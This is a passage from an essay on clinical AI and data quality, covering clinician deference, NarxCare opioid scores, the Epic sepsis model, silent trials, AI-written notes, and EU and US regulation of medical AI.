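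Software design can also lead clinicians to follow an algorithm despite their doubts. The Atlanta researchers showed their interviewees two mock alerts recommending a different intravenous fluid. One had buttons to accept or reject the change, and the other had already changed the order, so a doctor who disagreed had to cancel it. Ten of the 11 preferred the first. If a hospital installed the second, a busy doctor who seriously doubted the data could end up following the algorithm by doing nothing.

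This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In experiments, many clinicians followed wrong advice even though no hospital rule required it and no order changed by default. The South Carolina interviews concern how people make and pass on data, so they show how gaps persist in datasets, not why a doctor accepts a score. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change a rule or a default and see whether the same clinicians deferred less while their opinions stayed the same.

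### Hopes for a more objective judge

Some clinicians expect algorithms to be more objective than people. In the 2024 interviews by Bienefeld and colleagues, a nurse said that decisions about which treatments still made sense for very ill patients would be more ethical and objective if AI could "show all the facts and the prognosis". That comes close to the belief that the data are complete. An attending physician made a more modest case for AI, saying that doctors have cognitive biases and find rare diseases hard to diagnose.

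The belief also appears in print. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* describes one promise of machine learning as an algorithm that would "objectively synthesize and interpret the data in the medical record" and avoid the biases of scientists and clinicians. The paper also lists biases that affect data scientists, including a tendency to work with incomplete data without realizing it.

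Only a minority of doctors may think AI is better at diagnosis than doctors are. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* summarizes a 2024 survey of 351 doctors in Pakistan, in which 20.2% thought so and 61% were concerned about trusting it completely. Even the 20.2% don't necessarily think the data are complete, since they may just think that software makes better use of an imperfect record than doctors do, as Meehl found with simple formulas.

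Patients are divided too. In focus groups described in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, people doubted that medical records were accurate enough to train AI, because they had found errors in their own, including procedures that never happened. But one participant hoped that developers could teach AI to counter prejudice, such as the habit of blaming every complaint on a patient's weight, while recognizing that AI might absorb the prejudice instead.

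The 2026 survey *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* found that 36% of respondents leaned towards the view that AI would make fewer errors than doctors, while 29% leaned towards the opposite view. Half thought you could not trust a computer to make medical decisions, yet 48% wanted AI to check doctors' judgement. In another 2026 survey, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 62.8% of 524 American adults most trusted a doctor who made a complex diagnosis without AI.

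Trust may depend on the task. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, published in September 2026, prostate cancer patients rated their trust from 0 to 10. The median was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. But at least half of the patients trusted AI at least as much as a radiologist to read scans. This distinction is reasonable, since software and a radiologist may work from the same image, while a urologist can also talk to the patient.

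### What an answer about trust can show

Larger surveys of physicians give more precise percentages, but their respondents are often atypical. Between August and October 2024, researchers for *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* contacted 7,475 physicians with intensive care experience, received 620 questionnaires and analysed 445. About 82% of these respondents were men and 92% held leadership positions. Their attitudes toward AI were rather positive, and 87.1% wanted AI that the treating physician could understand.

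Suppose half of those physicians liked AI, and that 12% of that half replied but only 4% of the other half did. The response rate would be 8%, as it was here, and 75% of the replies would come from physicians who liked AI. Nobody knows whether enthusiasts were more likely to reply, and people with strong objections might have been just as likely to. Another German survey, *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), had 498 participants, 303 of them radiologists, probably because the national radiology society helped distribute it.

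Many respondents also have little experience with what they are judging. Most of the doctors in the German focus groups for *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care* (2025) had hardly used AI at work, so they discussed hypothetical cases. Respondents may also mean different things by AI. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in late 2024. A few months later, only 22 of the 57 clinicians in Atlanta said they had used AI in clinical practice.

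The word "trust" is just as vague. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) surveyed 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia. Of these, 165 trusted AI recommendations at least partly and 128 thought AI would always need human oversight, so at least 92 (165 + 128 − 201) held both views. The views are compatible, but we can't tell from either answer whether a doctor who holds both would question Maria's score of 2.

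Stated doubts are also a poor guide to conduct because many of them concern other people. The intensive care physician in Atlanta feared that colleagues would treat AI's output as golden, and 81.1% of the American adults were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI too heavily. People who worry that others will rely too heavily on AI can still do so themselves. Vinas and colleagues found no significant relationship between how reliable doctors thought an AI was and the decisions they made.

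Few surveys separate views of the data from views of the algorithm, although a doctor's trust in AI may not reflect how accurate or complete they think patient records are. *Personal Health Data in Healthcare* (2026) is a partial exception. Health students in its focus groups questioned whether data from apps and wearable devices was accurate and whether it represented people who don't use such devices.

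Researchers could avoid these ambiguities by asking for a number that they can check. They could show clinicians a record with "no" under pain on exertion and ask how likely it is that the pathas such pain anyway. In the invented group of 1,000 women whose records match Maria's, the answer is 10%. A clinician who says 0% trusts the entry completely, whatever she thinks of AI. Researchers could then observe whether she asks her next patient about pain when climbing stairs.

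## Observations of systems in clinical use

### An opioid score that doctors are afraid to contradict

In more than 20 American states, doctors can look up a patient's scores in NarxCare, software made by Bamboo Health, before prescribing an opioid. The scores run from 000 to 999 and draw on the state's prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies report dispensing. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, three of the scores rank the patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other people in the same state. A fourth, the Overdose Risk Score, compares the patient's prescriptions with those of people who died of accidental overdoses.

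WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes the case of Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. She went to hospital in July 2020 and was given opioids. On the fourth day, a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart", and said she needed help that was "not pain-related". The hospital discharged her before she could find out which prescriptions the staff member meant. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

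Medicine prescribed for Kathryn's two sick rescue dogs may have raised her NarxCare score, but the evidence does not settle the question. Vets had prescribed the dogs opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, and prescriptions for animals go under the owner's name. Kathryn worked out this explanation herself after reading other patients' accounts. She also took a benzodiazepine herself, which is a known risk when combined with opioids. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, who use NarxCare as their test case for meaningful human control, treat the explanation as settled. A reporter who had covered her case wrote only that the score "seems to have been elevated" by the dogs' prescriptions, in a later article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The company behind NarxCare says that pets' prescriptions very rarely drive up a score.

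If Kathryn is right, the database correctly recorded that pharmacies had dispensed those drugs under her name. The mistake was to read a household's prescriptions as hers alone. Anyone at the hospital could have cleared this up by asking her.

Patients can't look at NarxCare, so it is hard to find out how often such things happen. A woman in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* was convinced that her scores had affected her care, but nobody had mentioned a score when doctors refused her medication.

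*Doctor and Pharmacy Shopping* (Delcher, Harris and colleagues, 2021) is the source of a figure critics often cite, that 20% of patients flagged for "doctor shopping", or collecting prescriptions from many doctors, have cancer. The study applied a widely used rule to a large group of commercially insured Americans, flagging those who filled opioid prescriptions from five prescribers and five pharmacies within 90 days. In 2017, nearly a fifth of those flagged had a cancer diagnosis. By then the rule flagged very few people, about 5 per 100,000 enrollees with a controlled-drug prescription in each quarter. The figure doesn't come from NarxCare and can't be assumed to apply to its scores, although they probably pick out some of the same people because they also rise with the number of prescribers and pharmacies (*About NarxCare*, Appriss Health, now Bamboo Health).

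### What goes into the score

Critics and Bamboo Health disagree about which data NarxCare uses to score patients. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, following the law professor Jennifer Oliva, write that a history of sexual assault, a criminal record and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy affect a patient's score. Oliva argued in *Dosing Discrimination* that such data can repeat existing inequalities. People in rural areas, for example, have to travel further for any treatment. Bamboo Health replies that NarxCare has never contained criminal histories, sexual assault histories, medical claims or health records, and that the Overdose Risk Score uses ten inputs, all from the state databases.

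The company's marketing contributed to the dispute. In its *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), the company told customers that the data behind its predictive scores "may include medical claims data, electronic health records, EMS data and criminal justice data". It later told WIRED that it had designed the Overdose Risk Score to accept such data but that no state had chosen to add any. Both statements could be true, because the product sheet described what the product could do, not how states used it. However, some states store drug convictions in the monitoring database, so a score could in principle draw on criminal records without an outside source.

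If the company's account is right, the score is less open to accusations of discrimination but more obviously incomplete. Bamboo Health says the score leaves out mental illness, addiction, lung, liver and kidney disease, and previous overdoses, all of which it says may affect the risk of a fatal overdose.

The score's accuracy is also unclear. The company trained it on more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 who had not. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from the company's technical documentation, using Californian prescription data and a national set of insurance claims. The precision of their models (the share of flagged patients who had the outcome) was between 0.01 and 0.32, compared with the 0.75 the company had reported.

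The researchers who rebuilt the models acknowledge that this doesn't prove the company wrong. Their data did not identify overdose deaths in the same way, so they had to predict different outcomes, such as whether a patient received medication for addiction. Precision also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The company's figures imply that its model caught about 57% of the deaths. Assuming the company tested the model on equal numbers of people who died and people who survived, a precision of 0.75 would mean that it also flagged 19% of the survivors. In a population where 1% have the outcome, the same model would have a precision of about 0.03, which is well within the range of the rebuilt models.

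Even a precise overdose risk score might not help patients. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive in these studies, but nobody had tested whether using it led to fewer overdoses or better care. A review published in September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, still describes independent validation of such scores as limited.

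### Why prescribers comply

A doctor who knows all this may still be afraid to prescribe. Most states require prescribers to consult the monitoring database and can take away their licence if they don't. This rule doesn't oblige them to follow the score, and Bamboo Health says that nobody should refuse medication because of NarxCare alone. But in some states the police and federal agents can see the same records, and other algorithms compare each doctor's prescribing with that of colleagues. The Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit that works on substance misuse, told Axios that doctors fear prosecution if they prescribe to someone with a high score (*FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, 2023). Sarah Wakeman, an addiction specialist in Boston who uses NarxCare, told WIRED that prescribers "have gotten really scared".

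The company has given conflicting guidance on how to use the score. McElfresh and colleagues found that its marketing described the score as a way to raise awareness, not as a basis for decisions, while its user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges.

The evidence about doctors' fear of investigation comes mostly from interviews and advocates, and doesn't show how many patients have lost treatment because of it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study in which clinicians said they had declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Those clinicians were reacting to the database in general, which would worry some of them even without a score. Still, fear explains at least some of the deference to NarxCare better than dataism does, because a doctor who is certain that the record is wrong about Kathryn has as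 much to lose from an investigation as one who believes every entry.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, usually becomes apparent within days, so hospitals can check a sepsis alert much sooner than an overdose score. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a patient's risk from the electronic health record, and hospitals can have it alert staff when the risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

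Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63. With a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis.

Part of the gap comes from when the scores were calculated. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the Michigan researchers left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria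 for sepsis, and to 0.53 using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so the model seems to have learned largely from signs of that suspicion. The Boston study of laboratory tests found the same kind of information in the hour at which doctors ordered the tests.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once, which are the hospitals that most need a good alert. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled the available studies and found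 an average AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%. Almost all the variation between results therefore reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital.

All of this concerns the first version of the model. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients' data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the second version also uses a different type of model and a newer definition of sepsis as its label. When the meta-analysis appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that most of its studies examined first-generation models and that Epic already advised customers to validate Epic's models locally.

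The second version of the sepsis prediction model seems to perform better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

A model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alerts when the disease is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else. It will flag 40 patients with sepsis and about 143 without, so about 22% of the flagged patients have it.

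The alerts may seem worse than that to staff, because the software recalculates each patient's score throughout the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies judge a model by each patient's highest score. Nurses, however, have to respond to the current score. If only 5 of every 1,000 scores come shortly before sepsis, a model with the same rates will flag 4 of those and about 149 of the other 995, so fewer than 3% of its warnings will be correct. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeated alerts, but they then need to check that they aren't silencing useful ones.

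### Running a model where nobody can see it

Hospitals can run a silent trial to discover many of these problems before a model affects anyone. They connect the model to the live record system so it scores real patients as their data arrive. The software stores each score with the time and hides it from the staff, who treat the patients as usual. Once the outcomes are known, researchers compare them with the stored scores. They can also count how many alerts each threshold would have produced on an ordinary shift.

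Testing a model on old records can miss faults that appear in a silent trial. If a nurse entered a blood pressure two hours late, the finished record may look as if the reading had been available all along. In a silent trial, the model does not receive the reading until the nurse enters it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found differences from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients. If the hospital had put the model into use without a silent trial, doctors would have received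 useless predictions from a model reported to be highly accurate.

A silent trial can't show what doctors will do with the output, since they never see it. Its labels also come from ordinary care and have gaps.

### Radiologists who questioned the software

When staff can see a system's output, some question it and others ignore it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed both in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a field study of radiologists in a major American hospital. Three departments were using AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three, the tools often contradicted the radiologists' first impressions without giving a reason, which made the radiologists less certain.

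Only the radiologists working on lung cancer regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They questioned the results by going back to the images to work out what the software might have responded to and comparing that with their own reasons. The other two groups did not make this effort, and the results had little influence on their conclusions. Fear and automation bias would both be expected to cause too much deference, but in these two departments the more obvious problem was that radiologists made little use of advice the hospital had bought.

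The study describes how people worked but does not measure whether the radiologists who questioned the AI made fewer mistakes. Questioning also takes time. Radiologists are in a better position to question the AI than a doctor with a risk score, because they can examine the disputed spot on the screen again.

### Counting overrides and judging them

Many hospitals record how often clinicians override their software, but a high rate could mean either that the advice is poor or that the clinicians are careless. To tell which, someone has to judge whether the overrides were justified.

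Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) assessed whether prescribers were right to override drug warnings in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. American prescribers had received 157,483 warnings over three years and overridden 52.6% of them. Reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and considered 53% appropriate. If the sample was typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all warnings and rightly dismissed slightly more. The reviewers approved of 92% of overrides of allergy warnings, many of which presumably concerned old or doubtful allergies, but only 12% of overrides of warnings about poor kidney function.

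These warnings followed fixed rules, so they are not clinical AI in the sense used here. The study is still a useful model for research on AI because it shows that the same doctors can be right to ignore one kind of advice and wrong to ignore another. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate for every kind of warning would have handled allergy warnings worse.

Reviewers who work from the record can approve an override only if the doctor wrote down a reason for it. This weakness in the method would matter more for a risk score.

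### Detection without AI after routine use

Overriding the software also takes skill, which clinicians might lose if it does part of their work. The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible adenomas (growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer) on the video during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

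One explanation is that the doctors had got used to the software pointing things out and searched less carefully when it was off. But the study was observational, with no comparison group of centres that had never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate. The centres' workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

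In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. In most trials, such software increases detection, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. But a loss of skill could have lowered the rates both with and without AI if it outweighed the help from the software.

Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. A change of habit seems more likely, and might be easier to reverse. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months, then have all of them examine patients without it. If the effect is real, it doesn't depend on what doctors think of the data, since a doctor with a low opinion of the software could still stop searching one corner of the screen because a box usually appears there.

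### Predictions that make themselves look right

A model in use also changes the data that people later use to judge it. If a prediction leads a doctor to treat a patient differently and the treatment affects the outcome, that outcome still enters the record as if it were independent evidence about the prediction. Intensive care doctors know this problem from treating comatose patients. If they withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and the forecast can't be proved wrong.

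Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analysed the problem mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In one of their examples, a model correctly predicts that patients with advanced cancer die sooner if their tumours grow fast, so doctors withhold radiotherapy to spare these patients the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours may respond best to radiation, in which case the decision harms the patients who would have benefited most.

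Some invented numbers show how this could look to the hospital. Of 200 patients, 100 have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. All receive radiotherapy, and within six months 60 of the first group and 30 of the second have died. A model trained on these patients correctly gives a risk of 60% for fast-growing tumours and 30% for slow-growing ones. The hospital then introduces a rule for patients whose risk is above 50%. The table shows what happens to the next 200 patients if the rule is to withhold radiotherapy, and if it is to add a second treatment that works.

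| | Deaths, fast-growing | Deaths, slow-growing | All deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Radiotherapy withheld at high risk | 90 | 30 | 120 | 0.81 |
| Second treatment added at high risk | 40 | 30 | 70 | 0.55 |

Withholding radiotherapy causes 30 more deaths but sharply raises the model's AUC, because nearly all the patients it marked as high-risk now die. The second treatment saves 20 people and lowers the AUC to little better than chance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore keep withholding radiotherapy and stop giving the second treatment.

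Comparing predicted with actual risk would give some warning, since the model predicted 60% and the true figure is now 90% or 40%. But the hospital might attribute the change to sicker or healthier patients and retrain the model on the new data. Under the harmful rule, the retrained model would predict 90%, and the next patients' outcomes would match that prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that if a model's predicted risks match the outcomes equally well before and after a hospital starts using it, using it has not changed those outcomes and so can't have helped.

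These results show what can happen but not how often. The remedy is to measure whether patients do better when doctors use the model, preferably by randomly assigning it to wards or patients. Predictions from a silent trial are also unaffected, because nobody acts on them.

NarxCare could produce a similar loop. If a practice drops a patient because of a high score, she has to find another prescriber and perhaps another pharmacy, and both can raise her score. The next doctor would then see more evidence of doctor shopping, partly because the first practice dropped her. There seem to be no published studies of how often this happens.

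### Notes written by AI

Software now also writes part of the record. Many doctors use programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Future models will learn from these notes, so mistakes in them could affect more than one patient.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured errors in notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of consultations. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences, produced under 18 combinations of instructions and methods. The transcript didn't support something in 1.47% of the sentences, and the notes left out 3.45% of the relevant content. The clinicians considered 44% of the unsupported sentences serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If unsupported sentences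 were scattered at random, about 36% of notes with 30 sentences would contain at least one. Better instructions reduced the errors. The experiment didn't measure how many errors doctors would catch before signing, and some of the researchers worked for a company that makes this kind of software.

Notes that people write are an imperfect standard for comparison. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp and colleagues, 2022) found that 50.1% of the text in one American health system's notes duplicated text already in the same patient's record. Doctors also leave things out, as Maria's did. A program that picked up her mention of the stairs might well have included it in the note, but it couldn't have included anything the doctor never asked about. So AI-written notes could make the record more complete while adding some false statements.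 Studies that count only one kind of error can't show which effect is larger.

Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, predicts that if hospitals repeatedly train models on notes that earlier models wrote, each generation will describe unusual patients in slightly more ordinary terms, until rare diseases disappear from the data. In Shih's thought experiment, a future model copies the correct measurement from a cancer patient's scan but describes the growing tumour as normal activity. A tired doctor might accept the description because the number is right and the sentence reads well.

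The prediction is based on experiments outside medicine in which language models trained on their own output got steadily worse, a process called model collapse. Koul and colleagues gave a similar warning about synthetic records.

Hospitals are unlikely to train models only on the output of language models, because new patients keep arriving with laboratory results, scans and biopsies that no language model produced. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models did not collapse when the researchers added artificial data to the real data instead of replacing it. Shih's claim that training on artificial data "inevitably" leads to decline is too strong, but Shih also admits that the clinical predictions are speculative and that nobody has observed such a decline at scale.

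Shih proposes that software mark every entry AI helped to write, and that hospitals keep a separate store of documents written and verified by people. The drawback of a separate store is that it would hold fewer and older cases, along with the prejudices of the people who wrote them. Marking entries is worth doing even if collapse never happens, because without it researchers in ten years won't be able to tell which notes to examine.

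### Systems that helped patients

Some systems built on the same imperfect records have been followed by better outcomes. One of them is TREWS, which warns clinicians of sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at five American hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, so they evidently did not accept every alert. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody had confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert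 had been confirmed within three hours.

This comparison could make the system look more effective than it is. Clinicians probably confirm an alert faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and patients with confusing symptoms may do worse for other reasons. Wards that respond quickly to alerts may also be better staffed. The adjustment can account only for recorded differences.

The evidence is stronger for STORM, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses for the same purpose as NarxCare. STORM estimates the risk of overdose or suicide for patients on opioids. McElfresh and colleagues contrast it with NarxCare because its developers defined what it should achieve and then tested whether it did. The developers built it using data from 1,135,601 patients, nearly everyone who received an opioid prescription from the health service in 2010. Doctors see the score, the factors behind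 it, and a list of measures to consider, such as coordinating care with the patient's other doctors.

Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2023) reported a randomized trial in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*. A health service required a team of clinicians to review the case of every patient above a risk threshold, and lowered the threshold at different times in different medical centres, in random order. The trial covered 140 centres and 44,042 high-risk patients. Patients had 22% lower odds of dying within four months when the requirement applied to them (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%).

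Doctors in every centre could already see the score, so the trial tested the compulsory reviews, not the score's accuracy. The researchers found no effect on overdoses and other serious events, so it isn't clear how the reviews prevented deaths. But unlike in Kathryn's case, a high score meant that several people had to look at the patient's treatment again, which gave them a chance to find out what the score had missed. STORM's predictions are less accurate for veterans who are older, female or not white, and when McElfresh and colleagues wrote about it in 2023, its developers had last updated it with data from 2014 and 2015.

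## Legal rules on data quality, oversight and liability

The American veterans' health service required a team to review a patient's treatment after staff saw a high score. Most laws on clinical AI apply at an earlier stage. They regulate how developers handle data and design software, and leave clinicians to decide what to do when they disagree with the output.

### What the European Union requires of data

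Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern systems classed as high-risk, which include most diagnostic software. The Act's requirements for data and human oversight do not yet apply to medical devices.

Article 10, whose current wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. These requirements address three of the four claims that make up the belief in faithful data: coverage, accuracy and completeness. The fourth claim concerns labels. The Act's preamble extends the same requirements to them in the passage given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty of its own.

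Article 10 also requires developers to examine how people made the data. Without this requirement, its other demands might suggest that a developer who tries hard enough can produce a faithful picture of patients. Developers must consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them. They must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and identify gaps that would prevent compliance with the Act. They must also look for biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as might happen with an opioid score.

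The duty to state assumptions could have exposed the fault in the American software that used cost as a proxy for need. Its developers would have had to write that spending shows how much care people need, and a reader might then have asked about patients who get too little care. However, a developer can state a false assumption in good faith. Article 10 also sets no maximum error rate or measure of representativeness. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late.

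Some errors are invisible in the finished dataset. Maria's "no" under pain on exertion looks like every other "no", and the law presumably doesn't require a developer to trace thousands of former patients and ask whether they had pain when climbing stairs. It could reasonably require the developer to keep blanks separate from negative answers, which takes almost no effort if done early.

To look for bias, developers may need sensitive information such as ethnicity. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows them to use it under strict conditions. For example, they may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission doesn't help if hospitals never recorded the information, and they usually don't record skin tone.

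Developers describe their data in full in technical documentation for regulators and the organizations that assess products. Clinicians may see little of this, because the instructions that accompany the software need to describe the training data only where appropriate.

### What the law gives an overseer

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do and to interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any situation, and to stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

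These requirements apply to the product and don't protect a doctor whose hospital disciplines her for overriding it or whose patient sues her. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. That could help a doctor who disagrees with the product, but the article doesn't set how much time she should have for each patient.

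Doctors can also find an output hard to resist even when they can reverse it. The mock alert in Atlanta that changed the fluid order by default would probably satisfy Article 14, since a doctor could cancel the change.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance either. The physicians in Qazi's study had taken a course that covered how to evaluate a language model's advice, but they still scored lower when the advice contained errors. Developers also can't control other likely causes of overreliance, such as a crowded waiting room.

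Article 4 already imposes a weaker duty. Developers and the organizations that use their systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendments specify that they needn't guarantee any particular level of it. Even basic teaching could help, since most clinicians in the American experiment with biased models didn't know that such bias was possible.

### When the European rules reach medical devices

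The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the laws listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment before sale. Annex I includes the EU's two regulations on medical devices, so the date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, which Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) also gives.

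The date for emergency triage software is less clear, because Annex III lists triage as a use in its own right. If a hospital bought a machine-learned version of the HEART score to decide which patients to see first, the software might be both a medical device and a listed use. Article 113 sets the dates but doesn't specify which would apply in that case. Under the regulation, such products go through the assessment procedure for devices, which supports the later date but isn't conclusive.

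Many older systems could remain outside the rules. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The requirements could also change before 2028. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 10 and 14, it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from Team-NB, an association of organizations that certify devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

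A wider reform of device law might change that. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a position that would remove duplicate requirements. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would profit from more inspections, but the concern is reasonable if the duties that replace Articles 10 and 14 are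 weaker. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiating with the member states.

Meanwhile, manufacturers must follow the existing device regulations. These require clinical evidence that a product is safe and performs as intended, but contain nothing like Article 10's list of questions about training data.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the rules depend largely on whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support from the definition, and this exclusion is the basis of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review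 the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails any of these criteria can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

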